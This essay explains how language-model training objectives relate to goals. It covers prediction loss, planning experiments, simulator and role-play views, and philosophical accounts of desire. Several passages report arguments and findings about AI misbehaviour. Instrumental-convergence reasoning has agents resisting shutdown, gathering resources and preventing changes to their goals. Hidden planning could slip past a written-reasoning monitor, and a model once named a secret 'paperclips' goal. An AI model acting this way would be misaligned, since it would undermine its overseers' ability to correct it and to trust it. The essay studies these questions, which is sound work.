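# How the training objective of language models affects what they do in the world

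## Language models, agents and goals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do coding agents that edit files and run programs with little supervision. Developers begin by training all of these models on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals their developers did not choose, so it matters whether this training gives a model goals about anything beyond the text it produces. Some researchers think that a model trained only to predict text has no such goals and is fairly safe for that reason. Others suspect that a good enough predictor could acquire them without anyone noticing, or that later training instills them.

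### How developers make a present-day model

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before training starts, the developer fixes a vocabulary of tokens, and software splits all text into them. The larger of the six K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and the smallest has 64,256, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The smallest model therefore needs more tokens for the same passage. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

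Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The network learns to predict the next token in sequences of about 8,000 tokens, drawn from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens this way. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data are synthetic (generated by software), so it is only loosely accurate to say that these models are trained on human text.

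Developers usually pretrain a network to predict text for the knowledge and skill it needs to predict well, rather than for the predictions themselves. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution, which a network needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue correctly. A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues documents, so if someone types in a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a worksheet would. It can still act as a crude assistant if given the right opening. The paper describes how researchers in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

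Many developers now add a midtraining stage, which keeps the prediction objective but changes the data. In this stage, K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on about 1.9 trillion further tokens of longer and more carefully chosen documents, including agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a model working through a task with tools. NVIDIA does something similar because ordinary pretraining data contain almost no such records, as Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) explain in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They collected over a million of these records. When training on them, they penalised the network for mispredicting the assistant's turns, including its commands, but not the tools' replies, because training on the replies too made the final results worse. The network still learns by prediction, but it now learns to predict an agent's next move. In a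 test on repairing real software, after identical later training, a model with no midtraining solved 59.7% of the tasks, one with midtraining but no agent records solved 60.5%, and one with the records solved 63.5%.

Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model again learns to predict text, this time demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores the outputs or their results, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists for search, tool use and other work. Each acted in a practice environment, such as a search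 engine or a simulated user, while a verifier scored the results. The team then merged the five into one network and, departing from the usual order, finished with fine-tuning on demonstrations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, calls it "a sculptor, not a source" on the grounds that it can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, but how far this is true is disputed.

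The phrase "trained to predict text" is accurate for pretraining but describes the finished product poorly. Some developers say openly that they want to produce an agent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company hopes to give its models, states the central aim as "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

### Predictors and agents

A weather forecaster and a person seeding clouds may know the same things about the atmosphere. The forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%, and revises such forecasts if they keep failing. The cloud seeder wants rain and sends up another plane if the sky stays dry.

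A predictor, like a forecaster, outputs its estimates of what is or will be the case, while an agent selects its outputs for their expected effect on some outcome. Marks and colleagues use "agency" in roughly this second sense, to mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions and acting to bring about the preferred states, though they warn that no definition is well established. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a definition based on the network's internal workings. Under this definition, a network plans towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The network need not contain an explicit list of goals, since outcomes and plans could be implicit in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

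The important kind of goal is a goal about the world, which is a disposition to bring about some state of affairs beyond producing the output. For example, making it rain over the valley would be a goal about the world, but stating the correct probability of rain would not, even though this takes skill and the forecaster may work hard at it.

### Agency as a matter of degree

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a matter of degree, along three dimensions. Real systems therefore do not divide neatly into those that only predict events and those that act to change them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues work at LawZero, a research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI without goals of its own.

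Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. Intelligence, as Fornasiere and colleagues use the term, covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from what one knows. A system is an agent to the extent that it scores high on all three, and they argue that taking any one of them away removes much of the danger. For example, a highly intelligent system with many affordances but no preferences would have no reason to choose one action over another.

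A training objective affects goal-directedness most directly. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. One learns from the plain record of what it observed, and they count it as having no goal. The other learns under a rule that gives one category double weight, which they count as a preference. When the evidence for "cat" and "dog" is evenly balanced, the plain classifier does best by answering 50% for each, while one with double weight on cats does best by answering 67% cat. The example is limited because the weighted classifier does nothing to bring more cats into existence and has a skewed estimate more than a goal about the world. But it shows that the scoring rule alone can introduce a preference. On this account, a language model that has learned only the distribution of its training text would also count as having no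 goal.

The objective also affects intelligence, because training to predict text leads the network to learn arithmetic and everything else it can do. The model's affordances depend mostly on whoever deploys it, who decides whether its text goes to a reader or to a command line. A base model connected to a command line can run the same commands as a fully trained agent, though it will use them much less effectively. Even text on a screen is a kind of affordance, because people act on what they read.

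The deployer can also supply some of a model's goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a predictive model can easily be made goal-directed by instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good responses), reinforcement learning, or a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model inputs and carries out the commands the model writes. A scaffold requires no further training. Humans are agents, so when a model that continues human text is given an opening that states a goal, it will often write what someone pursuing that goal would.

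### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that a system has only because it helps with some other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents would share a few instrumental goals almost regardless of what they were ultimately for, which Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, a system meant to cure a disease and one meant to win as many chess games as possible would both do better with more money and computers, and neither could make further progress once switched off. Ngo and colleagues add two more instrumental goals to acquiring resources and staying switched on: persuading others to do what the system wants, and preventing anyone from altering its goals.

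Ngo and colleagues credit a mathematical version of this idea to Turner and colleagues in 2021, who define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals and prove that in many environments the best strategy for a randomly drawn goal tends to lead towards situations of high power. For example, an agent might be able either to accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or to stay on and choose among three others. If the four outcomes are ranked at random, each is equally likely to come top, so staying on is the best move under three-quarters of the rankings. With 99 outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the figure is 99 in 100. This holds even if the agent has no fear of shutdown, because staying on keeps more options open and its favourite outcome is probably among them.

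The argument has to start from a goal about the world, because an agent that is indifferent among the four outcomes has no reason to avoid shutdown, however intelligent it is. A forecaster can aim at accurate prediction with or without such a goal. If the job ends with the best estimate for tomorrow, given today's readings, the forecaster has no preference about what tomorrow is like and no use for resources. But a forecaster who wants an excellent record over the next ten years does have a use for them, and prefers some futures to others, because more weather stations, a more predictable climate and keeping the job would all help.

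Even given a ranking, the conclusion is only a tendency. Training does not draw goals at random, and a system won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. The scope of a goal also matters. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but point out that a coffee-fetcher needs to survive only until the coffee arrives. They are concerned with goals that cover long periods and large scales. They accept that a network might also learn goals that restrain such behaviour, but doubt that these would be free of loopholes.

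### Rewards, aims and effects

Discussions of language models often confuse what the training objective rewards with the trained network's goals and the effects of its outputs. The objective is the easiest of the three to establish, because someone wrote it down as a formula or a scoring program.

The training objective does not determine what goals a network ends up with, if it has any. Training keeps whatever scores well, and networks with different goals can score equally well on the training cases. Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which took a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the program still competently collected keys it had no use for. A language model's goals could also differ from its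 training objective. A model trained to have a low prediction loss (the penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next) need not have the goal of making that loss small by any available means, though Ngo and colleagues list such a goal among those that training might produce.

A language model's effects also depend on who or what receives its output. A hurricane warning can empty a coastal town without the forecaster wanting the town empty. Similarly, if a base model completes a script with a command that deletes files and someone runs the script, the files are deleted whether or not anything in the network aimed at that. So a model trained on a harmless objective can still cause harm, and the harm is only weak evidence that the model had a harmful aim.

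Published work disagrees widely about whether language models have goals and, if so, where those goals are. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model of human text has no goals as a predictor and gets them from what developers do to it afterwards. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views without choosing one. On what they call the operating-system view, the network is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the characters whose words it produces, including the helpful assistant. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and plays the assistant to serve them. On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters, and its choices can serve a goal that none of the characters has. Ngo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to produce networks that plan towards broad goals, some of which conflict with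 what people want. A predictor with no goals could also change events, because people act on its predictions or software executes its text.

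## What next-word prediction rewards

During pretraining, the training software calculates a penalty from the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. Almost everything a base model can do comes from repeating this over trillions of tokens, so the penalty formula strongly affects which behaviour pretraining can encourage.

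### The prediction loss

The penalty for one token, called the prediction loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded token. For a whole text, the software adds these up:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the recorded tokens, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token given the first. Suppose the recorded next token is "Monday". If the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693, and if it assigns 0.8, the loss is 0.223. The loss falls to zero at a probability of 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0.

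During training, the model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, whatever it predicted earlier. If the recorded token is "Monday" and the model put most of its probability on "Tuesday", it incurs a loss for that prediction but still continues from "Monday". This is called teacher forcing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) stresses how much it differs from ordinary use, when the model reads back its own output.

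The loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Say that "Monday" follows a certain passage 70% of the time and "Tuesday" 30%. A model that gives "Monday" 0.7 and "Tuesday" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.611. Shading the forecast up to 0.9 raises the average to 0.765, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.693. In general, if q(v) is the true probability that token v comes next and p(v) is the model's probability, then

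average loss = −Σ q(v) log q(v) + Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

where the sums run over every token in the vocabulary. The first term, the entropy, depends only on the text, so no model can reduce it. The second can never be negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, the sum of q(v) log [p(v) / q(v)] is at most the sum of p(v) − q(v), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Equality requires p and q to agree on every token. The best possible model therefore reports the true conditional distribution of the text, much as a forecaster scored this way does best by giving honest odds.

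A model that assigns the right probability to every next token also assigns the right probability to whole documents, because a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a next-token predictor can therefore, in principle, represent any distribution over text, including text that takes a lot of planning to write.

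### No credit for consequences

The last thing the network computes is a score z(v) for each token, which it turns into a probability by taking exp z(v) and dividing by the total for all tokens. Substituting this into the loss and differentiating gives a very simple gradient, the quantity that tells the software which way to move each score:

gradient for the recorded token = p(v) − 1

gradient for every other token = p(v)

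Training moves each score against its gradient. If the model gave "Monday" a probability of 0.5, "Tuesday" 0.3 and "Friday" 0.2, and the next word in the record is "Monday", the gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the update raises the score for "Monday" and lowers the other two. All the changes deeper in the network follow from these gradients by the chain rule of calculus.

The gradient depends only on the model's probabilities and the recorded token. Suppose the sentence is about the day a bank run began, the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.8, and publishing that forecast would frighten depositors into starting the run on Monday. If the recorded token is "Monday", the loss is still 0.223 and the gradient for "Monday" is still −0.2, because the sentence was written before training began and the forecast can't change it. If the recorded token were "Tuesday", the loss would be high,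 however many depositors the forecast could have frightened. Two models that give the same probabilities to the recorded text have the same loss, even if one would do far more damage when people used it.

The cloud seeder in the earlier comparison with a forecaster gains from sending up a plane because the reward depends on tomorrow's weather. The flight would gain the seeder nothing if the reward depended on last year's weather records. Pretraining is similar because it scores predictions against text that already exists. The software uses the predictions to compute gradients and then discards them, usually without anyone looking at them.

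This argument assumes that the record is fixed before the model produces its output. It weakens if developers later retrain the model on text that its own outputs have influenced, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning. It also covers only what training rewards. Like the program that kept collecting useless keys, a predictor might conceivably acquire a goal about the world as a by-product, but not because pursuing that goal changed events and so lowered its loss.

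### What accurate prediction demands

An objective can be extremely hard to meet even if it doesn't measure consequences. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an interview transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks silently before answering. To predict a new answer well, a model has to work out how the professor will understand the question and what physics the professor will apply, because memorised phrases won't help much.

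Some direct evidence suggests that learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of what underlies it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work in which Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a network trained on sequences of moves in the game Othello. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this kind of learning to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain builds its picture of the world by constantly predicting its next sensory input. I would not take the comparison too far, since a brain also moves a body and experiences the consequences, but it makes it less surprising that a network could learn so much from such a narrow task.

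Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that nothing in this objective limits a model's skill to the human level. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict 89, and nobody knows a practical way to factor the products of large enough primes. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the results sections of scientific papers, which the researchers could write only after running the experiment, and about human mistakes, which people make without trying but a model has to predict.

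Several commenters under the post accepted this conclusion but objected to the reasoning. Yudkowsky calls the training task harder than being a human, and one commenter replied that this compares doing one task almost perfectly with doing another only as well as people do it. Being human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people do better at most of it. Others defended a narrower reading of the post, that a model at the human level could still lower its loss by becoming more capable. That reading seems right, and it is enough to show that human training data need not limit a model to human ability. How capable a particular network becomes depends on its size, design and data. No model can eliminate all of the loss. If a text records a fair coin toss and contains no clue to the result, the lowest possible expected loss on that word is 0.693 nats.

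A 2022 study by Shlegeris and colleagues, cited by Bachmann and Nagarajan, found that language models predicted the next token of web text better than people did, though the models' wide general knowledge may account for part of the difference. The same models were much worse than people at many other tasks, so superhuman prediction doesn't imply superhuman ability in general.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* goes further and claims that training a model purely to predict would probably lead it to steer as well. Part of the claim is that a good predictor has to direct its own attention to the most relevant parts of a problem. This is plausible, and the loss would reward it. The page also observes that the best way to predict something is often to act on the world, as when a scientist runs an experiment. But a network in pretraining cannot run experiments or change the recorded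 answer, so the loss does not reward learning to act on the world.

### Preparing for later tokens

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the network performs a round of computation at every token and produces internal numbers, called hidden states, that later rounds can use. The loss at the fortieth token therefore depends partly on what the network computed at the tenth, and training adjusts the earlier computation to reduce the later loss. People often call next-token prediction myopic, or short-sighted, because each term in the loss concerns a single token, but this is misleading about what happens inside the network.

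During training, the loss at later tokens influences the computation at earlier ones only through the hidden states. A model can therefore lower its total loss by computing information early that it will use in later predictions. Predicting dull words now to make the rest of the passage easier would not lower the total loss, because the probabilities the model outputs at the tenth token affect the loss at that token alone. At the eleventh, it reads the recorded text regardless of what it predicted.

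Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried to measure how much of this early work models do. Hidden states often contain information about later tokens, and the paper contrasts two explanations for this. Under pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the present one. Under breadcrumbs, what helps with the present token also happens to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained some "myopic" networks, in which the losses on later tokens could not influence earlier computation. These networks can still use the results of earlier computation, but training never rewards them for making those results useful later.

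The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually just has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it must add up a complicated function (a sine) of each of the previous ten. It does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives. In the hardest version, the sum is required only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines computed in advance are never used. Ordinary networks learned to compute them anyway and reached a scaled loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

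The difference was much smaller for human language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on short passages of text. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. So the model got most of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. The gap grew with model size in a second set of tests, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is still very small by 2026 standards. Those models had already had ordinary pretraining, so the comparison is less clean.

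A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), considers another reason why a network might compute something it doesn't need yet. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned for one position may also run at others where it has no use. A computation that looks like preparation may only be a side effect of this sharing. To rule this out, the study's training method gives earlier and later positions separate parameters.

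### Planning a rhyme

Looking ahead can also lower the loss on the current word, so even perfectly myopic training would reward it. Human writers plan, so predicting their next word can require guessing what they will say after it. One of the researchers behind Anthropic's study of planning gave an example in a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, a model has to have selected "astronomer" already to predict "An" and not "A".

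Rhyming verse requires a model to look further ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how the company's Claude model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had guessed that it wrote with little forethought until it neared the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their tools missed some.

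Later work suggests that this ability varies between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of openly available models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. The probes worked better on larger models. They then replaced that hidden state with one taken from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in every other model, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line. So a model can carry information about a future word without using it as a plan. *Before the Choice* also cautions that a probe may have learned to compute the answer itself.

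Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model plans only if some internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Suppressing the larger model's internal representation of "accountant" made it do worse, so the representation was helping it choose "an".

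The same models planned much less when writing couplets. Altering the larger models' representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words had. Planning several tokens ahead was rare. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) similarly found that signs of planning declined steeply with distance when two models generated random samples.

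These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of pretraining, because Claude and the main Qwen-3 models had also been through post-training, which could have strengthened any planning already present. They also provide little evidence about the largest models of 2026.

### A planning task that training fails to teach

A model may never learn to plan in training, even when it needs to plan to reach a low loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with a puzzle that looks very easy. Several paths lead out from a central point, and each point along them is labelled with a random number. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections between points, the centre, and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. The easy method is to start at the goal and trace the single path back.

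They trained several networks on 200,000 of these puzzles until the networks fitted the training examples perfectly, then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. The networks did no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, for example, they were right about a fifth of the time.

Teacher forcing was the cause. After the first step, the model is given the correct previous point and can find the next one by looking up what it connects to, without using the goal. Networks quickly learned this shortcut, so they could learn to plan only from the first step. But getting that step right requires the whole backward search, and getting part of the search right doesn't lower the loss, so training had no gradual route to the solution. With five paths, a network that has learned the shortcut and guesses the first step has a loss of log 5, or 1.609, on that step and almost none on the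 others. A network that planned would have a loss close to zero on every step, but the small adjustments of training don't produce one.

Two results support this explanation. The networks learned the task easily when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the path backwards from the goal. They also learned some of the simpler puzzles when the correct earlier steps were hidden during training. Later studies that reproduced the basic failure include *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that also training a network to predict its own next internal state seems to help, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

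The result concerns planning that a model has to do silently before its first word. A model that first writes out the backward path does not have this difficulty, so the result does not show that language models cannot plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a milder version of the same problem may explain why they found so little planning in ordinary text. If a model has not planned for "accountant" and predicts "a", teacher forcing still supplies "an" at the next step, so the mistake increases the loss on that one token and does not affect the rest of the sentence.

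### Planning a sentence and planning an effect

A model that writes "like a" to set up the rhyme "rabbit" is choosing its output for the sake of a later outcome, which is a small part of what an agent does. But that outcome is another word in the same text. Pretraining rewards this ability because human poets usually finish their rhymes. It doesn't reward plans to influence a reader, such as persuading them to buy something, because the model's output has no reader during pretraining.

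Text about people's plans comes closer to the worrying case. To predict the next line of a blackmailer's letter, a model needs some idea of what the blackmailer wants and which threats are likely to work on the victim. A model could use this knowledge to affect the world if something later gave it a reason to. But the prediction loss rewards the model for predicting the text accurately, whether the blackmail works or the victim goes to the police.

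Hanna and Ameisen see unspoken planning as a safety concern because a model could use it to pursue a secret goal without leaving any sign in its written reasoning for a monitor to catch. They found little complex planning of this kind in the Qwen-3 models, but expect more pressure to plan in models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, because those models must continue from text that contains their earlier mistakes.

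## Whether the goals belong to the model or to the characters it writes

To continue a blackmailer's letter well, a model has to infer what the blackmailer wants. If the letter is convincing, the goal of getting money could belong to the model or only to the blackmailer, a fictional character. There may also be no goal at all, only text that resembles what people with goals write. The distinction matters in practice because a goal in the network would be present under every prompt, while a character's goal might disappear when the model writes something else.

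The simplest answer is that a language model has no goals, or only the goal of producing likely text. Producing likely text is a fair description of what a base model does, but calling it the model's goal is a much stronger claim. A system with that goal would have a reason to steer towards dull, repetitive passages that are easy to predict, and pretraining doesn't reward such steering. The answer also doesn't help predict what a model will write in a blackmailer's letter, which requires thinking about blackmailers.

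### The simulator view

A well-known alternative comes from Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. It compares a trained predictor to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a burglar climbing through a window, but only the burglar has goals. On this view, the network is a simulator that supplies the rules for how a text unfolds, and the characters are things it simulates. The characters can have goals and make plans even if the network has none.

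Base models behave in ways that fit this picture. The same network will write characters with opposite goals under different prompts. It can also write both into one scene and drop them when the scene changes. If the story requires it, the model will write the mistake that ruins a villain's scheme, which would be odd if it shared the villain's aims. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom janus quotes, said soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 that it was "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents".

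Janus generalises this into the "prediction orthogonality thesis". A model trained to predict can simulate agents that have any objective and pursue it with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own abilities. For example, a very capable model can write a foolish character. So we can infer very little from a model's intelligence about what its characters will want.

The argument assumes that the network has learned only to predict. If it had also formed a hidden goal of its own during training, it could still write characters just as fluently, so the variety of its characters can't rule out such a goal.

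In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues made the closely related proposal that we describe a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, if a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, the sentence shows what a character of that kind would say and is weak evidence of fear in the network. Marks and colleagues give examples where this reading is hard to avoid. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged that goal. The model probably named a goal that suited the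 sort of AI people write about.

Post-training makes a pure simulator view harder to hold. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user flips a coin to decide the assistant's next task. If it lands heads, the assistant will solve a problem about dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over fifty versions of the test, the model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about 50%.

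A good predictor would assign a probability of 50%. The model's prediction was lopsided, and it was predicting the user's words, so it was not speaking as the assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired preferences that mirror the assistant's, or may have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the assistant would like. The assistant's traits may also have spread to everything the network writes, including other characters' lines. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that post-training changed more than the assistant's dialogue.

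In other cases, the same kind of model behaves much more like a plain predictor. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a data file and produced the rest of the file instead of a poem. If the network had a strong goal of its own, one might expect some sign of it when the assistant is absent, but Marks and colleagues typically saw none.

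### Working out who is writing

The simulator view does not explain how a network trained on text could contain anything like a character's goals. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes that the model infers them. People write with beliefs and purposes, so a model that infers the author's likely beliefs and purposes from the opening of a document will predict the rest better.

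Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and nothing in an article identifies its author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten items each.

Suppose that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and that the first three statements in an article all come from set A. A type B author could not have written them. A type A author would always write three statements from set A, while a type O author would do so only one time in eight. The odds are therefore eight to one that the author is type A, and the probability that the next statement comes from set A is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%, up from 50% at the start of the article. Making this adjustment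 lowers the network's loss, so training rewards keeping track of which type of author is writing.

The network learned to infer the type of author. A simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state at the fifth statement 98% of the time. Perfect reasoning from five statements would be right 97.9% of the time under the assumptions above, so the classifier did about as well as possible. The network's record of the author also guided what it wrote. When Andreas set the internal state to its average value for type A articles, the network wrote type A statements 89% of the time.

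Something similar happens with real text. In a 2017 study that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints.

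These results suggest that the encyclopedia network has no overall belief about whether the statements in set A are true, because its articles constantly contradict one another. Within a single article, however, it contains something that functions like an author's beliefs. Andreas argues that larger models do the same for desires and intentions, approximately and with many errors, and that they therefore have beliefs and goals only in the modest sense that a robot's route-planning software does. The evidence on desires is thinner than the evidence on beliefs, and it concerns a reviewer's wish to complain, which is a simpler purpose than a blackmailer's plan.

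### What it takes to have a desire

Some philosophers object to this discussion's premise that a language model is just predicting the next token. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that a thing's original purpose need not determine what it does now. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the makers added colours and moulds to suit them. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers never reworked the basic product for that, so on this account it remains a water displacer.

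Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers later train them to answer questions and give advice. A second argument is that a model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking tips both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first knows about no-hitters from the 1970s but little about whisking eggs. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the "just predicting" view to the idea in biology that natural selection acts only on genes, which misses how whole genomes and organisms are organised.

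Both arguments show that we can't learn everything about a model from its training objective. The first applies mainly to models that have been through post-training, since a base model hasn't been redesigned. Neither argument shows that a model wants anything, because something can have a function without wanting anything, as Play-Doh does.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) considers whether these models want anything. He adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which says that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour much better than the alternatives do. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then replied correctly that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there.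 The practical way to predict those answers is to suppose that the model believes Balzac married in Berdychiv, and by this test chatbots have millions of beliefs.

Dennett's method assigns a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs. It doesn't have to eat, reproduce or get along with others, so it has no reason to want to inform or persuade anyone. He credits it with a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game. In this game, the player receives text from an unknown source and has to give a reply that is cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Similarly, we can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it craves victory or enjoys company.

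He also considers whether the model's one desire might be to predict the next word. He thinks this interpretation may be possible but would be nearly useless, because to predict the model's answers about Balzac, we would have to attribute to it detailed beliefs about sequences of words.

Frankish's argument depends on the system only chatting. He grants that if we looked only at what people say, we might interpret them as players of the chat game too. We attribute more desires to people because their talk fits with everything else they do. A current coding agent reads files, runs tests and tries another approach when the first fails, so by the same standard we have more behaviour to explain. Frankish could expand the game to include commands, but wanting to play a game whose moves include deleting files is close to having a goal about the world.

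In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal states that represent the world, by the standards of several leading theories of representation. One of their main examples is a network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves. They think the evidence is inconclusive on whether models also have stable dispositions to act, which almost any theory of desire requires.

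Some of the evidence in favour comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of some money, and the other can accept it or reject it and leave both with nothing. Mei and colleagues found that an earlier version of ChatGPT offered more generous splits if it had previously played the recipient. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they break a large objective into smaller ones and revise the plan when it fails.

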